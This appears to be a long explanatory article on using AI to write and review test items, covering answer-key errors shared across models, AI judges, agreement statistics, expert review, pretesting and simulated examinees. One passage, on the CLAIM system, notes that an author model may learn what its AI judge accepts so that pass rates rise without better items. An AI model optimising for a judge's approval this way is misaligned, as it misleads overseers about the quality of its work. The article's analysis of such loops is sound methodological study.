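Developers often pick a checker from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this helps. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share that both accept is

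*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The measured correlations were 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If each model accepts 10% of wrong keys and their errors correlate at these levels, two models from the same family will both accept 4.2% of wrong keys, and two from different families will both accept 3.3%. If each model accepts only 5%, two from the same family will both accept 2.0%. At these correlations, halving the models' error rate therefore reduces wrong keys more than choosing models from different families. The correlations come from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so the figures for written answers may differ.

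Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that requires no key. A tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error, because the two answers contradict each other. With an adjustment for models' general tendency to answer yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of shared errors in written answers. It misses cases in which both models get both questions wrong, because those answers are consistent.

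Votes are more useful for finding doubtful keys than for deciding the correct answer. An exam board can send an expert every question with a split vote, along with a random sample of those with a unanimous vote. If 9% of the unanimous keys are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 94% chance of including at least one wrong key.

### Unit tests as the key

For a programming item, the key is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the candidate's code on chosen inputs and check the results. A test with the wrong expected result can fail correct code, and a set of tests that omits an important case can pass faulty code.

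A test with a wrong expected result is fairly easy to find, because it fails when someone runs it on a correct solution. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) describes 151 errors found this way in tests that three models wrote for a standard set of Python problems. All three models wrote some tests with wrong expected results.

Omissions are harder to notice, since a correct solution passes whether or not the missing test is there. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models, including GPT-5.4, write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. About a fifth of the tests did not run successfully, and wrong expected results accounted for 15.6% of the test failures. The tests that ran covered simple true-or-false inputs more than 93% of the time, but they covered empty inputs in only 38.8% of the cases where these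 applied, null inputs (no value at all) in 34.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. The tests were even weaker on error-handling code, scoring 0.100 out of 1 when the researchers altered that code to see whether the tests would detect the changes.

If an AI-written answer key concentrates on ordinary inputs, a dosing program that returns a normal-looking dose when the patient's weight is missing could easily pass. Shi and colleagues point out that human programmers also concentrate on ordinary inputs, so having a person write the key is not enough. A written list of unusual inputs that every item must test would help whoever writes the key.

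An author model should also write its tests before it writes a solution, because a model that sees the code tends to write tests that agree with it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written and asked the models for tests that would expose the faults. The tests found about 14% of the faults when the models wrote them after the faulty code, and 25% when the models worked from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. The 25% rate is low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find, but a model that misreads a task description when writing the code may also misread it the same way when writing the tests.

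### Computed, source-based and expert keys

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a model's opinion can calculate the key, take it from a document or ask experts.

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed the answer keys for the 3,920 programming problems in *AutoCodeBench* by running code. A DeepSeek model wrote a solution and a set of inputs, and the researchers' software ran the solution to obtain the expected outputs. The model then wrote a problem to match the solution. The key therefore records what the code does rather than what a model predicts it will do, which prevents a common kind of mistake. But the problem may still describe the code badly. Six professional annotators judged 87.6% of the problems they checked to be valid. They could see another DeepSeek model's comments as they worked, so their judgement was not fully independent.

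When a problem description doesn't specify how to handle a case, the solution's behavior becomes the answer key, and models related to the one that wrote the solution are probably the most likely to make the same choice. Chou and colleagues looked for such an advantage by tracking five models' scores while filtering the problems. One DeepSeek model stayed second and the other fell from third to fourth, and the researchers concluded that any bias was minimal. But a DeepSeek model had written the problems before the tracking began, so the comparison could not reveal an advantage that was there from the start.

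Anyone can look up the basis for a source-based answer key. Every multiple-choice question in the Colombian benchmark has a documented legal basis, such as an article of a law or a court ruling. But someone has to check the sources, because when models answered the benchmark's open questions, only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. Sources also change, and a key that follows an old law or drug guide would mark outdated answers as correct. One of the hardest questions depended on a 2024 ruling that the researchers think was too recent to be in the models' training data.

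Expert keys suit questions that neither a formula nor a document can settle, but experts make mistakes too. Manrique and colleagues received 1,084 questions from students and legal staff, discarded 42 and edited 93% of the rest. In most areas of law, only one specialist did the expert review, so there is no measure of how often two would have agreed. One faulty question remained, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Fourteen of the 15 models got it wrong, and the researchers found the error when they examined the questions that models missed most. The ten hardest questions also included one they classed as ambiguous, one they classed as a matter of contested doctrine, and two that relied on a document the models had not been given. When nearly every model disagrees with an expert key, the item is worth rechecking. The key may well be right, since models also tended to miss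 questions whose answer was "both" or "none of the above".

These studies differ too much in subject and method to show which kind of key is most accurate, so the choice has to depend on the item. In the dosing test, a program can calculate the answers to the 40 calculation items once a pharmacist has checked the formulas. For each of the 40 items on limits and rules, the key can cite a page in a dated edition of a drug guide. For the 20 judgement items, two pharmacists should answer separately before either sees the model's key. If they still disagree after discussing an item, it has no settled answer and should not count towards anyone's score.

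## Reviewing the items with AI and human reviewers

Once an item has an answer key, reviewers decide whether to keep it, change it or throw it out. They look for wrong keys, unclear wording, clues that give away the answer, unfair content and a poor match with the test blueprint. When an AI judge does this work and its verdicts guide later drafts, more items will pass. They may pass because they are better, or because the author model has learned what the judge accepts.

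### A closed loop, step by step

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, describe a large system of this kind called CLAIM. It writes English items for American schools, from grade 1 to grade 12, to match 755 standards in the Common Core curriculum. It works as follows:

1. A request fixes the grade, the standard, the type of item and the difficulty. The software adds ten rules drawn from past mistakes, three accepted items, and three rejected items with the judge's reasons.
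2. The author model, in the role of a "curriculum architect", lists three or four misconceptions that students may have, drafts the item and goes through a 12-point checklist.
3. In the same conversation, a new prompt tells the same model to act as a hostile reviewer. For a fill-in-the-blank item, it tries each accepted answer in the blank, names three to five others that an expert might write, and checks whether the nearby words give the answer away. It then returns a corrected item.
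4. A commercial AI judge, different from all the author models, scores the item on more than 100 criteria. The weakest area limits the overall score, and the item passes if that score is above 0.85.
5. The software files the item as an accepted or rejected example and turns the judge's corrections into rules for future items of the same type and standard.

Over three weeks in early 2026, the judge scored 43,227 items from ten author models, and the collection grew to 44,844 rules. In the final production run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 items, of which 97.8% passed. The judge is a language model, though Chen and colleagues call it an "expert evaluator". No student answered any of the items, and the researchers have yet to run their planned check of 360 items by two human raters. Items labelled hard passed about as often as items labelled easy. These pass rates show that the judge accepted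 the labels, but they don't measure how students would do.

The same judge supplied the corrections that became rules and measured the result. As rules accumulated, the pass rate of one author model, Kimi K2.5, on grade 12 fill-in-the-blank items rose from 68.6% to 88.5% in a week. Much of that gain may be real, since some of the rules corrected mistakes, such as a claim that a capital B has one round part. But if the judge repeatedly rejected some phrasing for no good reason, avoiding that phrasing would become a rule too, and the pass rate would rise in the same way.

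The rules were also labelled unreliably. The software labelled each rule by searching the judge's comments for keywords, and it favoured a mix of labels when choosing rules for a prompt. When GPT-5.1 relabelled 450 failed items, it confirmed only 6% of the phonetics labels and 3% of the spelling labels, because the judge often mentioned spelling while criticising something else.

It is also unclear whether the hostile review in step 3 helped. Only two models wrote fill-in-the-blank items both with and without it. With the review, one model's pass rate was 6.2 points higher and the other's was 3.7 points lower.

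### Three outside judges and the meaning of kappa

Chen and colleagues then had three models from other companies rescore 390 items. They drew 300 at random, 100 of each type, and added 90 that CLAIM's judge had failed, because a random sample would have contained too few failures. The models used a different rubric and were not given the earlier verdicts. Each model agreed with CLAIM's judge on 77% to 79% of the items.

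Raw agreement can mislead, because reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Suppose two reviewers each reject 20 of 1,000 items:

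| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 963 | 17 |
| **A rejects** | 17 | 3 |

The two reviewers agree on 966 of the 1,000 items, or 96.6%. But two reviewers who each accepted 98% of items at random would agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08%, so kappa is (0.966 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.13. Only three items were rejected by both reviewers. If each had rejected half the items, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 96.6% would give a kappa of 0.93.

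In the sample of 390, kappa with CLAIM's judge was 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Qwen3-235B. When the researchers reweighted the sample to match the real failure rate, all three kappas were about 0.13. The new judges agreed with each other no better than they did with CLAIM's judge. Before reweighting, kappa was 0.40 between Gemini and GPT-5.1, and 0.12 or less for the two pairs that included Qwen. Capable models therefore disagree a good deal about which items are acceptable, and CLAIM's judge is not an outlier.

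A low kappa doesn't prove that the 97.8% pass rate is wrong, because a few disagreements will sharply lower kappa when failures are rare. Gemini rejected 56% of the items that CLAIM's judge had failed, GPT-5.1 rejected 35%, and Qwen only 8%. CLAIM's judge was also inconsistent. When it scored 2,778 items again, it reversed its verdict on between 2.6% and 6.6% of them, depending on the type of item. By comparison, only 2.2% of items in the production run failed, although the rescored items were not a random sample.

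Established testing programmes reject far more. In *Automated item evaluation*, Maeda and Lu (2026) analysed 52,759 items from Smarter Balanced, which tests American schoolchildren in English and mathematics. The programme had permanently rejected 34% of all the items and 30% of the English ones. It dropped 14% of the total before any student tried them and another 20% afterwards. Some rejections were unrelated to content, and the figures count rejections at any point in an item's life, so they are not directly comparable with CLAIM's. Still, many faults probably get past expert reviewers and are found only when students answer the items.

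### Why multiple-choice items pass more easily

In CLAIM's production run, 99.1% of multiple-choice items passed, compared with 96.5% of fill-in-the-blank items. The outside judges mostly found a wider gap. The table gives the percentage of the 300 randomly chosen items that each judge accepted. Multiple-select items are like multiple-choice items but can have more than one correct option.

| Judge | Multiple choice | Multiple select | Fill in the blank |
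|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM's judge | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 96 | 67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 95 | 87 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Which model writes the items also matters more for fill-in-the-blank than for multiple choice. Five models wrote grade 12 fill-in-the-blank items under the same rules and with the same judge, and their pass rates ranged from 82.8% for GPT-5.4 to 96.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The four models with multiple-choice results, a partly different group, all had pass rates between 95% and 99%.

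Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the right answers come from. In a multiple-choice item, the writer invents the options, so a reviewer only has to check that one is right and the others are wrong. A fill-in-the-blank item needs a list of every acceptable answer, and the writer doesn't get to choose which answers are acceptable. If the dosing test says that penicillin can cause a severe ___ reaction and the key lists only "allergic", a pharmacist who writes "anaphylactic" loses the mark.

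More rules did not solve this. About 12 rules were enough for multiple-choice items, while the set for fill-in-the-blank items grew to 42. In a small audit of one model's failures, stricter rules reduced the number of answer keys with extra answers from eight to three but increased the number with missing answers from two to four.

Reviewers also have more trouble spotting missing answers than surplus ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same researchers, tested models on answer lists with both kinds of error planted in them. The models caught surplus answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can see a surplus answer on the page but has to think of a missing one. The outside judges' verdicts on CLAIM fit this. GPT-5.1 rejected 13 of the random fill-in-the-blank items that CLAIM's judge had passed, 12 of them because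 the key was incomplete.

A developer who watches the pass rate therefore has a reason to drop fill-in-the-blank items, which take more tuning and fail more often. The finished test would then measure whether candidates can recognise an answer, but an adviser on drug doses usually has to produce one. The blueprint can prevent this by fixing the number of items of each type, as it does for topics. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the exhaustive list of acceptable answers with a rubric, which leaves the difficulty to the person or AI judge who scores the answers.

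### Is review by a similar model circular?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that this sort of review is circular by construction. In their account, a step adds support to a claim only if it brings in a new observation or an independently validated rule of inference. Suppose one model writes an item whose answer key gives the right dose as 5 mg, and a second model replies that the key is correct. That reply is just more generated text. If the system counts the reply as evidence, the item goes from "draft" to "verified" although nobody has looked up or calculated the dose.

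They argue that a better second model would not help, since even a perfect one would produce claims rather than observations. Their proof assumes a system that treats all outputs as the same kind of claim, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets model-written text affect which claims it asserts. They believe most current agent software fits this description.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. Romanchuk and Bondar say that no experiment could test it, and they assume from the start that the quality of a model's reasoning never counts as support. A test developer need not accept that assumption. Suppose 10% of answer keys are wrong, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. Then only 2.3% of the accepted keys are wrong, and a more accurate reviewer would lower that further. But the developer can't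 learn the reviewer's accuracy from its own verdicts, and has to measure both rates on items whose faults are known independently.

Some benchmark developers hope to avoid this circularity by using models from different companies. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 Mini wrote the items, seven models from four companies answered them and three models from three companies judged the answers, with no human-verified key. The paper argues that a wrong key affects all models equally, and that at least one strong model would have given a different answer. Both arguments are doubtful, because a wrong key favours models that make the same mistake, and Kohli's study showed that even models from different families can all share an error.

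Romanchuk and Bondar's own solution is to count database records, sensor readings and calculations as observations, but never generated text. For test items, outside evidence can come from computed facts, source documents and people's responses.

In the companion study to CLAIM, when models tried to repair their own answer sets, the results were no better than their first attempts. For programming items, Chen and colleagues instead ran a solution known to be correct and used its outputs to replace the wrong expected results in the models' tests. This method works only where a correct solution already exists. For one model, it raised the share of test sets that accepted the correct solution from 21% to 69%, and the repaired sets still caught about 95% of faulty programs.

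An AI judge is less reliable than a program at checking the same facts. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), AI judges and a fixed checking program received identical evidence about research claims with planted faults, and the judges found fewer of the faults. Giving the judge a calculator made little difference. Where both versions of the judge finished, it found 318 of 484 faults with a calculator and 307 without, but it gave fewer correct verdicts overall with the calculator.

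A calculation can also depend on a judgment. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) generates test items from heart recordings, share prices and weather data, with code that works out each answer from the data. One example item asks whether a share price shows strong momentum. The code adds three measures, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and compares the total with 0.7. The arithmetic is exact, but a financial analyst might reasonably choose other weights.

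Source documents tie test items to text that people wrote for another purpose. The items in *RPC-Bench* (2026) come from real peer reviews of research papers and the authors' replies. Models split up, reworded and filtered this material, and human annotators made 66% of the revisions to the answers.

Human responses can show where a model's simulated responses misrepresent test takers. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares human and model responses to a questionnaire on using computers and mobile devices. Analyzing either set flagged much the same items for review. But 14.2% of people gave the lowest response to every computer item, while none of the simulated respondents did, so only the human data showed that the questionnaire needed easier items.

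### Comparing the safeguards

One safeguard is to give AI reviewers only simple tasks. Gwiazda and colleagues had their AI reviewer check whether an item suits its subject, whether it needs the data to be answered, and whether it is unambiguous, while code handled the answers. This limits the damage from a shared misconception, though judging ambiguity can take expertise.

Fairness review is a poor task to hand over to AI. Maeda and Lu trained a model on Smarter Balanced's past decisions, and it flagged 64% of rejected items overall but only 27% of those rejected over bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility. A very small model without that training did no better than chance. Developers can test an AI reviewer before they rely on it. *BenchMarker* (2026), for example, compared its flags for badly written multiple-choice items with human annotations.

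Another safeguard is to use different model families for different roles. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found little overlap in the errors that different models catch in psychology papers, which favours a mixed panel. This seems at odds with the shared mistakes in answering questions described earlier, but finding a flaw in a long paper may depend more on chance than answering a short question does. Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. The AI judges in *EngTrace* (2025) showed no preference for their own families, yet each accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps it judged from nearly every model.

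It is easy to only partly separate the models that build a test from the models that take it. Gwiazda and colleagues used a Claude model to write the items and excluded Anthropic's models from the final test. But GPT-4o proposed topics, reviewed the items and helped to filter them, and then took the test.

Independent expert review adds a reviewer who does not share the models' training. In *STAIR-AIG*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) asked one expert and four OpenAI models to rate 24 AI-written critical-thinking items separately, using the same criteria. The expert considered 6 of the 18 multiple-choice items ready to use, while o3-mini approved 15. Another model, o1-mini, approved 5 and was about as strict as the expert overall. For the six fill-in-the-blank items, the expert rejected four of the reading passages, and the models rejected none. The expert objected that some answers appeared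 word for word in the passage, that some material was culturally one-sided, and that some items tested reading comprehension instead of critical thinking.

With only one expert and 24 items, the gap could partly reflect the expert's high standards, and no student data showed who was right. Kim and colleagues kept the ratings separate, but they do not say that the expert was blind to who wrote the items. The CILS item writers were. A stricter review would hide both the author and the other verdicts, because a reviewer who has seen that a model approved an item may check it less carefully. Expert review can also fail outright, as it did on the California bar exam of February 2025.

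Planted errors show how much a human or AI reviewer misses, but they are harder to make than they sound. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* describes 100 errors planted in ten papers, and models found the first versions so easily that the results were useless. Deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, produced better errors.

The planted errors must also be real errors. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers see an original experiment design beside an altered one and choose the sounder design. After choosing, they learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential. *EngTrace* adds a control for reviewers who object to everything. Each judge sees the altered step and the original step separately, and gets credit only for flagging the altered step and not the original.

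The dosing test could combine these safeguards. Once the answer keys are set, an AI reviewer from a different developer flags unclear wording and clues to the answer. It can send an item back but can't approve one. Two pharmacists then review all 100 items without seeing the AI's comments, each other's verdicts or the author's name. The exam board mixes in 40 items with planted faults, such as a missing acceptable answer or a question that leaves out the patient's weight.

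If the pharmacists catch 30 of the 40 planted faults, they find about 75% of faults, with a margin of error from 60% to 86%. If they also find 12 real faults, the test probably had about 16, so about four remain, or between two and eight given the margin of error. The estimate holds only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so the board should model them on faults from past exams. It should also keep them out of the author model's prompts, or the next set of items will avoid those faults and the count will make the test look better than it is.

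## Trying the items out on people and on models

Reviewers can only predict how an item will perform. To find out, test developers need answers from people, or from models standing in for them.

### How pretesting works

In a pretest, a testing programme mixes new items into a real exam without telling candidates which ones they are or counting them towards anyone's score. Candidates therefore try as hard on the new items as on the rest, and the programme learns how each item performs before that item can affect a decision. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 300 medical students answered each item in a public set of 667 from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). If 70% of candidates answer an item correctly, a sample of 300 will usually give a figure within about 5 percentage points of that. With 30 candidates,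 the margin would be about 16 points.

The programme then looks at each item's difficulty and discrimination, and at which wrong options candidates chose. Suppose 300 pharmacists try a dosing item whose key is B. The table compares the 100 who did best on the rest of the test with the 100 who did worst.

| Option | Best 100 | Worst 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20 |
| B (key) | 22 | 41 |
| C | 70 | 31 |
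| D | 2 | 8 |

Weak candidates choose the keyed answer more often than strong ones, and most strong candidates choose C. Either the key should be C or the question has two defensible answers, so the item goes back to an expert. Hardly anyone chooses option D, which makes the item easier to guess.

Item response theory turns such responses into a description of each item. It uses the curve introduced earlier, which gives a person's chance *P* of a correct answer from their ability θ, the item's difficulty β and its discrimination α. Ability and difficulty share one scale, so programmes can compare items that different groups have taken, as long as something links the groups. The curve also shows how much an item reveals about a person:

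information = α²*P*(1 − *P*)

Ten items with the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1.3 provide 4.2 units of information about a person whose ability equals that difficulty, and whose chance *P* of getting each item right is therefore 0.5. Isley and colleagues convert a total *I* into a reliability of *I* / (1 + *I*), which gives 0.81 here, where 1 would mean no measurement error. For a person whose ability is two units higher, *P* is 0.93, the total falls to 1.1 and the reliability to 0.52. An item is most useful for people who have an even chance of getting it right, so a certification exam needs plenty of items that candidates near the pass mark have about an even chance of getting right.

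### A bank that is wrong throughout

Discrimination compares an item with the rest of the test. It can expose a flawed item among sound ones, but if every item measures the same wrong thing, they will all show high discrimination.

Pretesting can make a lopsided test worse. On the version of the dosing test with too few judgement items, candidate Y outscored candidate X despite being far worse at judgement. If most candidates resembled one or the other, the judgement items would have strongly negative discrimination, just like items with wrong answer keys. A board that followed the statistics would delete the judgement items and keep the calculation items.

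Computing discrimination separately within each part of the blueprint would prevent that mistake. To find out whether the whole bank measures the wrong thing, the board needs evidence from outside the test, such as records of the dosing errors that certified advisers later make.

### AI-written exams in 91 college classes

The field study by Isley and colleagues is the largest trial of AI-written items covered here. The researchers enrolled 182 American college classes, mostly in scientific and technical subjects, and analysed 91 of them, with 1,686 students. At the start of the spring 2025 term, everyone took the same test of quantitative reasoning. Near the end of term, 71 classes took exams that o3-mini had written for their courses, and 20 statistics classes took items from a 2012 Advanced Placement (AP) practice exam. The researchers told neither students nor instructors where the questions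 came from. Because both groups had taken the same opening test, the researchers could put all the items on one scale.

| | AI-written items | Expert-written items |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,208 | 478 |
| Answers correct | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty (β) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (α) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Items with low discrimination | 0% | 8.3% |
| Items with very high discrimination | 4.2% | 12.5% |
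| Average peak reliability of an exam | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The gap in difficulty is well beyond chance, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.94. It appeared even though the AI judge had kept the ten hardest questions for each exam and the prompt had asked for a set on which an average student would score about 50%. The gap in discrimination is much less certain, with an interval of −0.09 to 0.25, so the two kinds of item may well be equally good at separating stronger students from weaker ones.

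The study found no AI items with low discrimination, but this may be partly due to its method. Each AI exam belonged to a single course, and the average class had about 17 students, so few people answered any one AI item, whereas each of the 24 expert items had roughly 200 answers. To compensate for sparse data, the statistical model moves each item's estimate towards the average, and it moves the estimate most when the item has few answers. A poor AI item could therefore look ordinary, which makes the study weak evidence about individual AI items, though it is good evidence about them as a group.

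The comparison has other weaknesses. Instructors could assign either test as homework. The analysis assumes that students' ability stayed the same all term, so if the classes with AI exams learned more than the statistics classes, the AI items would seem easier than they were. o3-mini chose which expert items each statistics class received, and an instructor might have chosen differently.

### Easier items and the pass mark

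Ouazzani (2026), in *Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development*, found a similar pattern in field-test data from Part One of the Certified Internal Auditor (CIA) exam, a professional exam taken worldwide. The AI-assisted items were systematically easier than the traditional ones, even after accounting for candidates' regions, but they distinguished comparably well between stronger and weaker candidates. Fewer of their wrong options attracted candidates, which may be part of the reason they were easier. A candidate guessing among four plausible options has a 25% chance of being right, but if two of the options are obviously wrong, the chance is 50%.

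Easy items can still be good, but they change what a pass mark means. Suppose an exam has 100 equally difficult items with a discrimination of 1, and the pass mark is 70. The board replaces them all with items that are 0.8 easier on the ability scale, about the gap in the college study. A candidate who would have scored 70 can now expect 84, and one who would have scored 51 can now expect 70, which is enough to pass if the board leaves the pass mark unchanged.

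Equating prevents this by adjusting for the difference in difficulty. Here the board would raise the pass mark to 84, and the same people would pass as before. To find that mark, the board needs some items that appear in both versions, or people who have taken both. The college study used its shared opening test for this purpose. For an AI-written exam, the common items should ideally be a human anchor, with answer keys that no model set.

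Equating keeps the standard constant, but it can't restore lost precision. A borderline candidate now has an 84% chance of answering each item correctly instead of 70%, so each item provides about a third less information about borderline candidates. The board would need about 155 of the new items to distinguish between these candidates as well as 100 of the old ones did.

### Models as stand-in candidates

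Programmes have good reasons to look for a substitute for pretesting. It takes time and money and exposes unreleased items, as Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) point out in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*. Simulated candidates cost between one cent and $14 per 100, depending on the model, according to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*.

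The main difficulty with trying items out on models is that the models answer too many correctly. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón tested 12 configurations on the Spanish entrance exams, but these came from only four models: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, with two prompts for each setup. Because of the ceiling effect described earlier, the results can't rank most of the items by difficulty. Their correlation with human difficulty was 0.40, and it stayed between 0.31 and 0.40 whichever configurations the researchers counted. Items with images were unusually hard for the models, even when they could see the image, so an item's format may be part of what makes it hard for a model.

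Li and colleagues found the same ceiling when they treated 21 models as a class of students. Of the third of USMLE items that people found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Telling the models to act like weak students usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point, and GPT-5 went from 94.6% to 93.9%. The researchers also showed the models the answers and asked how difficult each item was. Across four exams, the models' estimates had an average correlation of only 0.28 with real difficulty, and they agreed with each other more than with the students.

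Simulation works much better when the models fail in realistic ways. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, simulated classes of 300 for 631 mathematics items from a national survey of American schoolchildren. They described four levels of achievement to the models and gave each level a realistic share of the class. The combined results from three of Google's Gemma models correlated with real results at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Models that were better at mathematics tended to simulate students less accurately. Giving the simulated students varied names also helped. The researchers couldn't establish why, and they warn that the names may have triggered stereotypes.

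Zhou and colleagues were more specific about what each student didn't know. They split the subtraction of fractions into five skills and told the model which ones a student had mastered, which allows 32 profiles. Without profiles, item difficulties estimated with Gemini 3.0 Flash had a rank correlation of 0.24 with those for 536 real students. With randomly chosen profiles, the correlation rose to 0.86. It reached 0.90 when each profile was as common as it was among the real students, but that figure is an upper limit because the proportions came from the same students whose results were being predicted. The test had only 15 items, all of them public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. Acquaye and colleagues' items are public too.

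School mathematics is a favourable case, because experts can list the skills and a missing skill leads to predictable failures. The difficulty of medical items is harder to predict. Xiong, Walker and Jiang asked models which of two items candidates would find harder, about 40 times per item, and combined the answers into a scale. This worked better than asking for a rating. With further signals added, the correlation with real difficulty reached 0.447 on the USMLE and 0.494 on the American licensing exam for physician assistants. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, reached 0.443 and 0.488 by rating each item, so greater ability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

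On the physician assistants' exam, the best predictions had a typical error of about 1.0 on the difficulty scale. Pretesting an item that 70% answer correctly on *n* real candidates gives an error of roughly 1/√(*n* × 0.7 × 0.3), which is 1.0 with about five candidates and 0.13 with 300. The predictions can still improve an estimate from a small sample, but they are far from accurate enough to replace a pretest.

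Difficulty is also easier to predict than discrimination. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 42 models estimate the discrimination of 793 English reading items. Among items at the same language level, the typical correlation between estimated and real values was 0.012. Calculating discrimination from the models' own answers to the items raised the correlation to 0.231, which the researchers judged too weak for calibration. Wrong answers are also hard to simulate. In the study by Acquaye and colleagues, simulated and real students had the same most popular wrong option on only 31% to 47% of items, compared with 20% to 25% by chance. Simulated candidates are therefore weakest at reproducing discrimination and wrong answers, the two kinds of evidence that would have exposed the wrong key in the dosing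 item.

Simulated answers can still look convincing to a developer who checks only their internal consistency. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, the consistency of the models' answers was high, at about 0.94, even though the models almost never gave the low responses that people gave.

Researchers can sensibly use simulation to decide which items to try on people first. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) proposes combining simulated rankings with small human pilots. It also cautions that a good correlation doesn't prove the rankings will help researchers choose better questions.

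### Keeping the items that models fail

Developers of AI benchmarks often try items on models and keep the ones that models get wrong, because items that every model solves can't rank them. This puts the models used to select the items at a disadvantage, the opposite of the advantage a model has on a test it wrote.

Suppose six equally good models each fail 30% of a pool of items, and their failures are independent. A developer tries the pool on five of the models and keeps the items that at least two of those five fail. On the kept items, each of the five scores about 52%, while the sixth still scores 70%.

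*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measured the effect in a grammar test covering 30 languages. Linguists wrote sentences with and without errors, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it. The five were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. After other linguists reviewed the sentences, the researchers chose 100 per language, favouring those that the most models had misjudged. They then rebuilt the set once for each model family, leaving out that family's model and keeping only sentences that at least two of the other four had misjudged. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing.

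| Family left out of the vote | Sentences kept, of 3,000 | Family's gain relative to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2,196 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 2,198 | +0.07 |
| xAI | 2,299 | +0.07 |
| Google | 2,405 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2,298 | −0.01 |

The best model scored only 0.36 on the full set, so the gains for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI are substantial. The disadvantage also extended to related models that had not been used in the selection. Grok 4.1 Fast was not in the ranking, so the whole xAI effect was on later Grok models, none of which had been used to select sentences. The rebuilt sets may not remove all of the bias, because they contain only sentences that passed the original selection.

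Choosing test items because models fail them can also exaggerate differences between models. On the full grammar set, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.36 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.18. On 541 more ordinary sentences, which at most one of the five models had misjudged, they scored 0.89 and 0.90. Someone choosing a proofreading tool would see a clear winner in the first pair of scores but almost a tie in the second.

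Filtering doesn't always produce a measurable bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer, which ought to have favoured those families. But with the Claude and GPT models excluded, the remaining models from the five families averaged 5.96, while three general-purpose models from other families averaged 6.17, though three models are a small comparison group. The mix of items can still matter a great deal. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes an experiment in which descendants of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen were nearly tied. Choosing questions with features that favoured one family or the other produced gaps of six to eleven points in either direction.

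A benchmark developer can avoid most of this by selecting items with models that won't be ranked, and by also reporting scores on an unfiltered sample. Similarly, an exam board that kept only the questions chatbots fail, to discourage cheating, would be choosing questions by a standard only loosely related to how hard human candidates find them.

### When human pretesting is indispensable

Items must be pretested on people when their scores or estimated difficulty will help decide whether a person passes. This includes unscored items used only to equate two versions of a test, because an error in their estimated difficulty moves the pass mark for everyone. Practice quizzes don't need human pretesting, since a bad question wastes only a few minutes of a student's time. A benchmark that only compares models with one another doesn't need it either, provided there is independent support for its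 answer key. But if its developers want to claim that a model performs as well as a qualified pharmacist, qualified pharmacists have to answer the same items.

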